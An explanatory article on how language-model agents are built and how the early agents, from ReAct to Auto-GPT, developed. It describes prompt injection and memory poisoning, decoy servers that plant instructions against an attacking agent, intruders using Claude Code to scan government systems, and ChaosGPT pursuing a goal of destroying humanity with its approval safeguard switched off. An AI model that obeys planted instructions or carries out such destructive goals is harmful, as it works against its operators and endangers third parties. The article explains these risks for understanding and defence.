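# AI agents built from memory, planning and action modules, and their benign and malicious uses

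## What a language-model agent is and what its modules do

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps. The program prompts the model for an action, runs that action on a computer, returns the result to the model and repeats the process until the task is complete or something stops it. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and security testers use them to look for weaknesses in their clients' networks. Intruders also use agents, sometimes the same products. Designs differ in detail but share five parts, which researchers call modules: an interface, a profile, a memory, a planning step and a set of actions.

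### From a model to an agent

A model without any of these parts is a function. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) write it as $y = LM(c)$, where $c$ is the context, usually text, and $y$ is the output. The context window is the fixed maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the model as a machine for continuing text. Such a model cannot inspect a company's servers, so if asked which ones run outdated software, it may explain how to find out, or it may make up a list.

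A person could make up for this by hand, running the check the model suggests, pasting the result under the earlier text and asking what to do next. They would have to paste everything each time, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is software that automates this work. It controls what text the model gets, which tools the model may call, where notes are stored and when the work ends. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction, describing Claude Code, the company's programming product, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

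*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each reply from the model is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to the user. One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

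The choice of harness can matter a good deal. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks. The model scored 36% under a harness written in code for that benchmark, and 57.3% when they gave Codex a short written version of the same working method. The makers of the code harness had developed it with a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a poor fit may explain part of the gap.

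Authors disagree about whether safety controls belong in the definition. De Macedo counts four necessary elements: the loop, the tools, the management of context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. He argues that without such a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves reasoning entirely to the model and has the harness accept the model's outputs as given, though it runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. Even a simple limit meets De Macedo's condition, but a loop with no controls would still act. It is therefore safer to use "harness" for all the software around the model and to treat controls as optional.

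### The five modules

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four modules: profile, memory, planning and action. The interface, which other schemes call perception, is a fifth. A module is a function that part of the agent performs, and one piece of code may perform several. An assistant that books train journeys for a family is an example of such an agent.

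The interface turns whatever reaches the agent into input for the model. Here, the agent receives the family's message, the rail company's web page and a PDF ticket. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats this step as a function that takes the state of the world and returns a partial observation. For example, if the interface cuts a timetable off after fifty lines, the fifty-first train is missing from the model's input.

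The profile is the standing text that sets out the agent's role, rules and way of working, with instructions such as "book second class" or "ask before spending more than 200 euros". The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles this text at the start of a run from separate blocks, including the agent's identity, guidance on each tool, and behavioural rules that include the safety constraints. The spending rule is therefore a sentence in the model's input, and the profile itself does not block a payment of 300 euros.

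Memory is the information an agent keeps, within a task or between tasks, and can bring back into the model's input. For example, an assistant might note in March that a grandmother needs a wheelchair space, then retrieve the note when somebody books her a trip in July. The growing conversation can serve as memory within one task, but the harness needs a store outside the model, such as a file or a database, to keep information between tasks. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports a test on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks span several sessions and depend on one another. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on a long context window alone.

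Planning means breaking a goal into steps, choosing the next one and revising the plan as results come in. The assistant settles the dates, then the trains, then the hotel. If the 9:10 train is full, it looks for a later one and moves the hotel check-in. Wang and colleagues find that plans that are never revised suit only simple tasks with few steps. Codex has a tool for updating the plan, but the plan is still text that the model wrote.

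The action module turns the model's output into effects. It fills in the booking form, pays, and sends the tickets. The model only produces a request, and the harness carries it out. This makes the action module the natural place for limits that hold whatever the model writes. For example, a payment function can reject any sum above 200 euros. Such limits may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the product's own tool for running commands, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

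### The loop in symbols

Du writes the agent's cycle as a pair of equations, one for choosing an action and one for updating memory. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) gives the standing instruction a term of its own. Combining the two, and spelling out the history and the world, gives for each step $t$:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t)$$

$$c_t = (p,\; g,\; m_t,\; h_t,\; o_t)$$

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t)$$

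$$s_{t+1} = E(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Phi(s_{t+1})$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

In the first line, the harness retrieves from memory $M_t$ the entries $m_t$ that seem relevant to the latest observation $o_t$. The second line assembles the context from the profile $p$, the goal $g$, the retrieved memory, the history $h_t$ of earlier actions and results in this task, and the latest observation. The model $\pi_\theta$ then picks an action $a_t$. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The action changes the state of the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the interface $\Phi$ turns part of the new state into the next observation. Then $U$ updates the memory. As Du stresses, a good update summarises, resolves contradictions and deletes as well as appending.

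Planning has no symbol of its own because it happens inside the model $\pi_\theta$, and the plan is stored as text in the history $h_t$. The model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed during a job, so whatever the agent learns is in the history or the memory.

The context $c_t$ has to fit into the window. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Repeated summarising can lose important information. In Du's example, an instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, survives one round of summarising but tends to be lost by the third.

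It also matters who writes each term. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it its goals, writes $p$ and usually $g$. But $o_t$ may contain a stranger's web page or email, and $M_t$ may hold notes that the agent took from such a page weeks ago. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines a harness by its aim of giving the model everything useful "and nothing irrelevant or misleading". Keeping out irrelevant or misleading text is hard when strangers supply some of the input.

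### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company hires a security tester to find outdated software on its forty servers, and the tester gives the job to an agent.

1. The tester's request arrives with a list of forty addresses. From memory the harness fetches a note made during last year's test: the mail server announces an old version number although the staff have patched it. The model writes a plan: scan, compare, double-check, report.
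2. The model requests a scan that asks each server which programs it runs and in which versions. The harness runs it. Thirty-eight servers answer and two stay silent.
3. The model requests a comparison of those versions with a public database of known flaws. Six servers match.
4. The mail server is one of the six. Because last year's note is in the context, the model adds a more exact check, which confirms the patch. Five servers remain.
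5. The model requests a second scan of the two silent machines. One now answers, with current software. The other is still silent.
6. The model writes the report: five servers that need updates, how serious each flaw is, and one server that the scan never reached. The harness saves a line for next year, the model returns a closing message, and the loop ends.

Most of this predates language-model agents. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes scanners that match software versions against lists of known flaws. It warns that scanners raise many false alarms and that administrators can alter the version a server announces, and it recommends that someone with expertise interpret the results. In the fourth and fifth turns, the agent does some of the interpreting that an ordinary scanner leaves to a person.

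### The same trace in an intruder's hands

An intruder could use the same agent with very little change to the six turns. The intruder may start with only addresses, but so may a hired tester. NIST describes tests that imitate an outside attacker, in which the testers receive little more than that. MITRE's *Active Scanning* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques, describes collecting the same version numbers to find a server vulnerable to a particular attack. MITRE has since added two campaigns to the entry in which intruders had Claude Code do the scanning, one of them against government systems in Mexico.

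The two runs differ in authorisation and in what happens to the report. Under NIST's scheme, a hired tester has documented approval from management before any testing begins, and the report goes to people who will fix the five servers. The intruder has no approval and treats the same five servers as ways in. Nothing the modules process reveals either difference. Even if the tester writes in the goal that the client has agreed, the intruder can type the same sentence.

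The context often holds hints about whether a scan is authorised. An instruction to hide the scan from the company's staff, for example, should sometimes be treated as strong evidence that it isn't. But NIST's guide also allows stealth in authorised tests, since a client may want to know whether its defenders notice an attack. A signed contract in the agent's files would be better evidence, if somebody outside the agent's loop checked that it was real.

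A tool or design that can serve both harmless and harmful ends is usually called dual-use. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, note that hacking agents can be used for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) as well as crime. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its rules for Daybreak, its suite of security products, which treat dual-use activity as abuse when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. The company therefore considers the customer as well as the request. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the same request being refused for an ordinary account but granted for one vetted before the agent's loop starts.

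All of this concerns operator misuse, in which an agent does harm that its own operator wants. In hijacking, an outsider makes somebody else's agent act against its operator or user, most often through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the agent reads as data. In the symbols above, the harm is in $g$ from the start in operator misuse, whereas in hijacking $g$ is harmless and the harm enters through $o_t$ or $M_t$. One run can involve both. For example, Pasquini and colleagues set up decoy servers whose replies contain planted instructions that turn an intruder's agent against the intruder when it breaks in.

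Controls inside an agent's modules can protect it from hijacking, because the operator wants the agent protected and so has good reason to keep them switched on. But an operator who means harm can remove any control from a harness they run, so the safeguards against them must be outside that operator's control, for instance with the company that supplies the model or in the defences of the system under attack.

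## The first agents: reasoning loops, memory and tools, 2022 to 2023

The parts of an agent are older than language models. A belief-desire-intention system, based partly on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, keeps a record of the world, a set of goals, and the plans it is carrying out. It picks those plans from a library written by a programmer. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom first built Soar, which works with if-then rules, in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Rules that match the current situation propose steps that would change it, and Soar applies the preferred one. If no step stands out, Soar opens a sub-problem and can store the solution as a new rule, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains. Soar could therefore learn, but Park, Morris and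 colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Agents* that agents of this kind could act only through procedures that people had written by hand. A language model can take the place of those procedures because it can propose a next step in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. Much of the rest of the design carried over, and *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps the old beliefs onto an agent's memory and the old intentions onto its plans and queued tool calls.

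### Reasoning between actions

By 2022 researchers had got language models to reason in writing and, mostly in separate work, to choose actions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put both into one loop that October. At each turn the model writes either an action or a thought. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought has no effect outside the agent. The harness simply adds it to the context. With $A$ for the set of actions and $L$ for the set of all possible texts, the model now chooses from

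$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

and a thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ changes only the context: $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes an excerpt from a run of this loop on a trivia question. The agent has to name the role on the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor who also starred in *Grown-Ups* is best known. It can search Wikipedia.

1. The model writes a thought: find both titles, then the actor they have in common.
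2. It requests a search for *Grown-Ups*.
3. The observation describes a BBC television film from 1980 and names six actors.
4. A second thought copies out the six names and makes the sitcom the next step.
5. The model requests a search for the sitcom. The observation reports that no page has that exact name.

The search has failed, but the six names and the plan are still in the agent's context, so it can propose a different search in its next thought.

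Yao and colleagues did no training for their main tests. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, one to six worked examples in which people had written down their thoughts alongside their actions. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. The ReAct agent succeeded in 71% of 134 games. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, succeeded in 37%. The other test was WebShop, a mock online shop with over a million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. ReAct succeeded in 40% of cases and an imitation-trained agent in 29.1%.

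The 71% comes from the best of six versions of the prompt. The average was 57% and the worst 48%, which still beat BUTLER's best. A cleaner test removes only the thoughts from the worked examples. The best ALFWorld score then fell to 45% and the WebShop score to 30.1%. Without thoughts, the agent lost track of what it had already done, or kept trying to use a pepper shaker at a sink that had none.

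On questions that required combining several Wikipedia pages, ReAct answered 27.4% exactly right, slightly fewer than the 29.4% the same model answered by reasoning in writing without access to Wikipedia. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of wrong answers, they found that invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for the other method. These errors frequently involved the model repeating the same thought and action over and over, a problem that Auto-GPT's users also encountered a few months later.

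Researchers dispute how much of the gain comes from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can disrupt it. This finding does not challenge the success rates, but it weakens the original paper's claim that people can understand and correct an agent by reading and editing its thoughts. If the thoughts are not what makes the agent succeed, reading them is a less reliable way to predict what it will do.

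As a simpler safeguard, Yao and colleagues also limited their model to very few actions, because they warned that a model connected to the outside world might look up private information or do harm. Theirs could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases in WebShop were not real.

### Written self-criticism

An agent running the plain ReAct loop keeps nothing from a failed attempt when it starts again. Shinn and colleagues added a short written note about each failure. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the score is bad, a further call to a language model produces a reflection, a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness stores the reflection and adds it to the actor's context for the next attempt, without changing the model's weights. It keeps only the last one to three reflections so that they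 fit in the context window.

In one ALFWorld game the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then found a mug on the first desk, next to a lamp. It took the mug, wrote that it now needed a lamp, and went to the second desk, which had none. It nevertheless wrote that it had found one there, then tried twice to switch it on. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on the first desk. The order of the search was hardly the problem, but the reflection included the lamp's location, and on the second attempt the agent went straight there and succeeded.

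With reflections, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over twelve rounds of attempts. A plain ReAct agent that could also retry stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. The evaluator here was a simple rule that made the agent stop and reflect if the same action had brought the same response more than three times in a row, or if the attempt had passed thirty actions.

Reflexion's best-known result is on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions. GPT-4 alone solved 80.1% of the problems, and with Reflexion it solved 91%. The agent wrote up to six tests for each function, ran them, reflected on any failures and rewrote the code before submitting a single answer.

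Reflexion depends heavily on the tests the agent writes for itself. On MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, it did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, 77.1% against 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues found that 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent stopped too early on these programs because its tests had missed the error. On fifty hard Rust problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered that to 52%, because the agent kept editing code that may already have been correct. Tests without reflection left it at 60%, and both together raised it to 68%.

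The model also has to be able to find its own mistakes. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, which requires more varied searching, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving.

The Reflexion paper suggested monitoring an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool. It also advised running such agents in isolated environments, because nothing checks the generated code before it runs. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) still builds one of its test agents on Reflexion, with a memory of three entries.

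### A town of 25 agents

Three notes are enough for repeated attempts at one task, but Park and colleagues wanted agents that stay consistent over days. In April 2023 they described Smallville, a game town with 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. Each character starts with one paragraph about their job and relationships, which the harness splits into their first memories. At every time step the model writes a sentence about what each character is doing, and the game moves the character's figure to match.

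The harness saves whatever happens near a character in what Park and colleagues call the memory stream. This is a long list of records in plain English, such as "The refrigerator is empty", each with the time of its creation and of its last retrieval. The list soon outgrows the context window. Summarising all of it gave bland answers, so the harness scores every record against the present situation and retrieves the highest:

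$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the record is created. For example, cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance is how close the record is in meaning to the present situation. To measure this, the harness turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

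Suppose Isabella, who works at the town's café, is planning a Valentine's Day party, and the question is who will help her. The two candidate records are that the refrigerator is empty and that her friend Maria has agreed to help decorate. The numbers below are invented. In this example, raw recency across the whole stream ranges from 0.786 (48 hours ago) to 1, importance from 1 to 9, and relevance from 0.20 to 0.80.

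| | Refrigerator is empty | Maria will help decorate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieval | 1 | 30 |
| Recency, raw → rescaled | 0.995 → 0.98 | 0.860 → 0.35 |
| Importance, raw → rescaled | 3 → 0.25 | 7 → 0.75 |
| Relevance, raw → rescaled | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.74 → 0.90 |
| **Score** | **1.33** | **2.00** |

Maria's offer scores higher although it is a day older. Raw recency takes about 138 game hours to fall by half, so without rescaling it would barely count over a two-day simulation, and importance, on its scale of 1 to 10, would almost entirely determine the ranking. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so memories that an agent uses tend to stay in use. If the harness had fetched the record about Maria an hour ago for some other reason, its recency would be 0.98 and its score 2.63.

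The formula doesn't account for where a record came from. A dramatic false record on the right subject would score highly, since the model would probably rate it as important and its wording would make it relevant. Park and colleagues warned of "memory hacking", in which a carefully crafted conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it didn't. Security researchers now call planting such records memory poisoning.

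With only observations to draw on, a student called Klaus, asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he only ever passed in the corridor, because Wolfgang appeared in the most records. The harness therefore also produces reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from the records, unlike Reflexion's notes on failure. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for the three most salient questions they could answer. It then retrieves records for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them and cites the records it used. One conclusion was that Klaus cares about his research, and with reflections he chose Maria, who also does research. The harness stores the conclusions in the stream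 with pointers to the records behind them, so a person could at least trace a strange belief to its source.

The third part is planning. Without it, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one, since each lunch was plausible by itself. To prevent this, the model first sketches the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours, and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The plan goes into the memory stream too. If something unexpected happens, the harness prompts the model to decide whether the character should react, and if so it rewrites the plan from that moment on.

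To find out what each part contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two simulated days and then repeated the interviews with parts of the memory blocked. They also paid crowdworkers to answer in character. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those used for players of competitive games.

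| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Losing observations caused the largest drop, and reflections mattered more than plans. But the test measured whether answers were believable, not whether the agents could complete tasks. It also blocked the memories only during the interviews, after the full agents had gone through the two days. Park and colleagues think that agents without these parts from the start would have done even worse.

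To test the whole town, the researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold the party, gave Maria a crush on Klaus, and left the rest to the agents. Twelve characters heard about the party and five came, including Klaus, whom Maria had invited. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to go.

The characters also made odder mistakes. Some began going to the bar at lunchtime once they had learned that it existed, and others walked into shops after closing time. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training rather than from anything in the town. Isabella accepted so many suggestions for her party that she gradually adopted other characters' interests. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be helpful made the characters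 too agreeable. Simulating two days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars.

### Skills stored as code

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs instead of the sentences held in the memory stream. The agent, which appeared in May 2023, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make better and better tools from them. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's inventory and location, then writes a program to carry it out. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages and the game's own messages, for example that a stick needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the code, for up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete, and if it is, the program goes into a skill library.

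Voyager's harness indexes each program by an embedding of its description. For each new task, it retrieves the five closest programs and adds them to the context, where GPT-4 can build a new program from them. Soar also stored its solutions, in the form of new rules, but Voyager's skills are ordinary code that a programmer can read and another agent can run.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 rounds, while Auto-GPT needed 92. ReAct and Reflexion never made one. Voyager was the only agent to make diamond tools, which it did in one of three runs.

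The rival agents were at a disadvantage because they were designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to the game. Voyager's library contributed less to its lead than the choice of tasks and the checking did. Without the library, Voyager made its first wooden tool after 7 rounds and its first stone tool after 9, about as fast as with it. When the researchers replaced the proposed tasks with random ones, the number of items fell by 93%, and when they removed the separate check for success, it fell by 73%.

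Without the library, Voyager's progress flattened out later on, and no run reached diamond. Wang and colleagues then put the agents into a new world with an empty inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, Voyager completed all four in every run. Auto-GPT completed none on its own, but given Voyager's library it completed three of the four at least once. Agents in the same game soon got much better. *Odyssey* (2024), which also uses a skill library, reports obtaining a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of runs.

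### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT brought these ideas to the public. Toran Bruce Richards released it as free, open-source software on March 30, 2023. According to Fast Company Middle East, he had wanted an AI agent that would email him the day's AI news, and found that existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning. In Auto-GPT, the user types a goal, GPT-4 divides it into smaller goals, and the program works through them in a loop like ReAct's. The project's description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, lists internet searches, short-term and long-term memory, and file storage. Within seven days, the project had gathered 44,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023).

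Similar programs followed, including BabyAGI, which ran three prompts in rotation: one carried out a task, one created new tasks, and one put the task list in order. It stopped when the list was empty. *Technical Dive into AutoGPT*, by sudoapps, describes BabyAGI as simpler than AutoGPT.

Users soon found that Auto-GPT often repeated itself or got stuck. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes agents that did the same task in a loop, or imagined a step and then could not get past it because they got so little outside feedback. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* also notes that such agents repeated their mistakes.

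The research prototypes help explain why. ReAct's agents got stuck in repetition even on short Wikipedia questions, and Auto-GPT's tasks were far longer. Reflexion and Voyager each had a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, such as a set of tests, a rule against repetition or a second model. There is no such test for a goal like "build a profitable business". When Auto-GPT ran unattended, it stopped once the model issued a command marking the task as complete, so the model that had made the mistakes also judged the result.

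Long tasks make this worse, because errors accumulate. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a chain of twenty steps succeeds only about 36% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model that looked capable in conversation could fail at most long tasks.

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) found that Auto-GPT-style agents beat models trained by imitation for its benchmark tasks, and that GPT-4 was the best of the language models. Results were poor on less structured work. *GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, introduced 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps of searching and reading. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. A table in *Eliza* (2025) gives Auto-GPT about 15% on the easiest questions,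 under 1% on the middle level and 0% on the hardest. Auto-GPT averaged 5%, only one point more than GPT-4 without the loop.

All of these scores are now out of date. By October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed an agent running Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% on GAIA's public questions, and agents have improved since.

### ChaosGPT

Six days after Auto-GPT's release, a video appeared of the program running with a destructive goal. Its user had named it ChaosGPT and given it five objectives, which The Quint lists as destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and attaining immortality. The user had also turned on "continuous mode", a single setting that removed the harness's main safeguard by letting the program run without asking for approval. The screen displayed a warning that the program might take actions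 the user "would not usually authorize".

ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and tried to recruit other AI agents to help with its research. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* put its total effect on the world at two tweets, posted from an account with 19 followers. GPT-4 accepted the goal of destroying humanity and started work on it despite the protections built into programs that use OpenAI's technology. BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* cited those protections as reassurance.

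ChaosGPT was a simple case of operator misuse. The Center for AI Safety judged that it lacked both the intelligence and the means to use a dangerous weapon, which explains its failure better than any safeguard does. Neither limit was likely to last, since newer models would plan better and operators could connect more tools.

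## How researchers settled on a common set of modules, 2023 to 2025

The prototypes had many parts in common, but each team named them differently. Reflexion and Generative Agents, for example, used "reflection" for two different things. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that such inconsistent terms made it hard to compare agents or to follow how they were changing. Their scheme was one of three that researchers proposed in August and September 2023.

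### Four modules

Wang and colleagues came first, dividing an agent into profile, memory, planning and action modules. Influence runs mostly one way in their scheme, with the profile affecting memory and planning, and all three affecting action. If the profile of the train-booking assistant contains the rule "book second class", that rule affects which fares the assistant notes down and which trains it includes in its plan, and the plan then determines what it buys.

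Many developers write each agent's profile by hand, which gives them close control but takes a lot of work when there are many agents. A model can also generate profiles from a few examples, though this gives developers less control over the result. RecAgent's developers wrote some profiles with ages, personalities and tastes in films, then had ChatGPT produce more. Other researchers took profiles from real data, giving GPT-3 the backgrounds of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies to see whether its answers would resemble those people's answers.

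Some agents have only short-term memory, which is text in the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this "unified" memory, and use "hybrid" for agents that add a long-term store outside the model. The store can hold plain sentences, embeddings, database tables or structured lists. Agents usually retrieve records by ranking them on recency, importance and relevance, as Generative Agents did, though many, including Voyager, use relevance alone. Agents that write to the store also need a way to handle duplicates and a full store. GITM, another Minecraft agent, merges its successful attempts at a subgoal into one plan once it has five of them. RET-LLM overwrites its oldest entries when the store is full. Wang and colleagues also count reflection, as the term is used in Generative Agents, as a memory operation.

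They divide planning according to whether the agent gets feedback after acting. Without feedback, a model may write a single chain of steps, write several chains and take the most common answer, or explore a tree of possible steps and choose among the branches. In LLM+P, the model translates the task into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program solves it, and the model translates the solution back. With feedback, the agent revises its plan using results from the environment, comments from a person or criticism from a model.

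Actions can draw on external tools, such as search engines, databases and other models, or only on the model's own knowledge. An action may change the agent's environment, trigger another action or change the agent's memory. In *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), Luo, Zhang and colleagues kept the same four modules but described them as a loop, in which results update the memory and feedback refines the profile.

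Few of the early agents had all four parts. Wang and colleagues sorted 31 systems from December 2021 to August 2023 by module, leaving a blank where a paper did not explicitly discuss one. All 31 have an entry for action, 22 for planning, 15 for memory and six for the profile. Only Generative Agents, ChatDev and MetaGPT have entries for all four, and the last two assign agents different roles in a software project. The scheme is better read as a list of parts an agent may have than as a description of a typical agent.

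### Perception, interfaces and kinds of memory

In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided the agent into perception, brain and action modules, with memory and planning inside the brain. In their example, someone asks whether it will rain. The perception module converts the question into a form the model can use, the brain reasons from the current weather and weather reports on the internet, and the action module answers and hands over an umbrella.

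Xi and colleagues included a perception module mainly so that agents could handle images and sound as well as text. The module also gives outside information a definite place to enter. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, such information goes straight into memory, so the diagram has no obvious place to check text from strangers.

Sumers and colleagues started from older systems such as Soar. In their scheme, known as CoALA, working memory holds what the agent is currently using, and long-term memory comes in three kinds. For the train-booking assistant, episodic memory would record that the family asked for a wheelchair space in March, and semantic memory would hold the fact that the grandmother uses a wheelchair. Procedural memory would hold the code for making a booking, and it also includes the model's weights.

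CoALA also separates external actions, which affect the world, from internal ones, which affect only the agent. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory, reasoning, which works on the contents of working memory, and learning, which writes to long-term memory. In each cycle the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, and carries one out. In these terms, ReAct reasons and acts on the world but never retrieves or learns. Voyager does all four, and it learns by writing new code to its long-term memory.

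Sumers and colleagues considered it much riskier for an agent to learn by writing new code than by storing facts or events, because new code can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Their scheme therefore leads naturally to permissions for what an agent can read and write. Their example shopping assistant can read and write its records of past customers, but can only read the list of goods for sale and its own code.

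*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but objects that it has no separate rules for how facts and events should persist. A fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, but the record of an event should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting pattern of behaviour. By that rule, the assistant could forget the March conversation but should remember the grandmother's wheelchair. *MAPLE* (2026) similarly objects that recent surveys treat memory as a single block.

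Authors rarely use the word "interface" for the part that handles input. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Model Based Agents*, call it "interaction" and report that Guo and colleagues listed an "interface" among the components of multi-agent systems. "Perception" is more common. For example, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, add perception, communication and learning to the familiar four modules.

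| Scheme | Input | Role | Memory | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No separate module | Profile | Unified or hybrid | With or without feedback | Tools or the model's own knowledge |
| Xi and colleagues | Perception | No separate module | In the brain | In the brain | Text, tools, physical movement |
| Sumers and colleagues | Part of external action | No separate module | Working, episodic, semantic, procedural | Decision cycle | Internal and external |
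| Bădică and colleagues | Perception | Profile | Short-term, long-term, retrieved knowledge | Splitting tasks, revising after feedback | Tools, physical movement; communication separate |

The schemes all include memory, planning and action, and differ mostly in how they divide these functions into categories. Voyager's skill library, for example, is an ordinary memory store in one scheme and procedural memory in another. Wang and colleagues discuss Reflexion under both memory and planning.

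### A module for security

None of these schemes has a security module. Ben Hassouna, Chaari and Belhaj (2024) added one in *LLM-Agent-UMF*. They also criticised the diagram by Wang and colleagues for leaving unclear whether the model, the tools and the data sources belong to the agent. To resolve this, they introduced the term "core-agent" for the software that coordinates the model and the tools. Other authors call something similar a harness. The core-agent contains the profile, memory, planning, action and security modules, but not the model.

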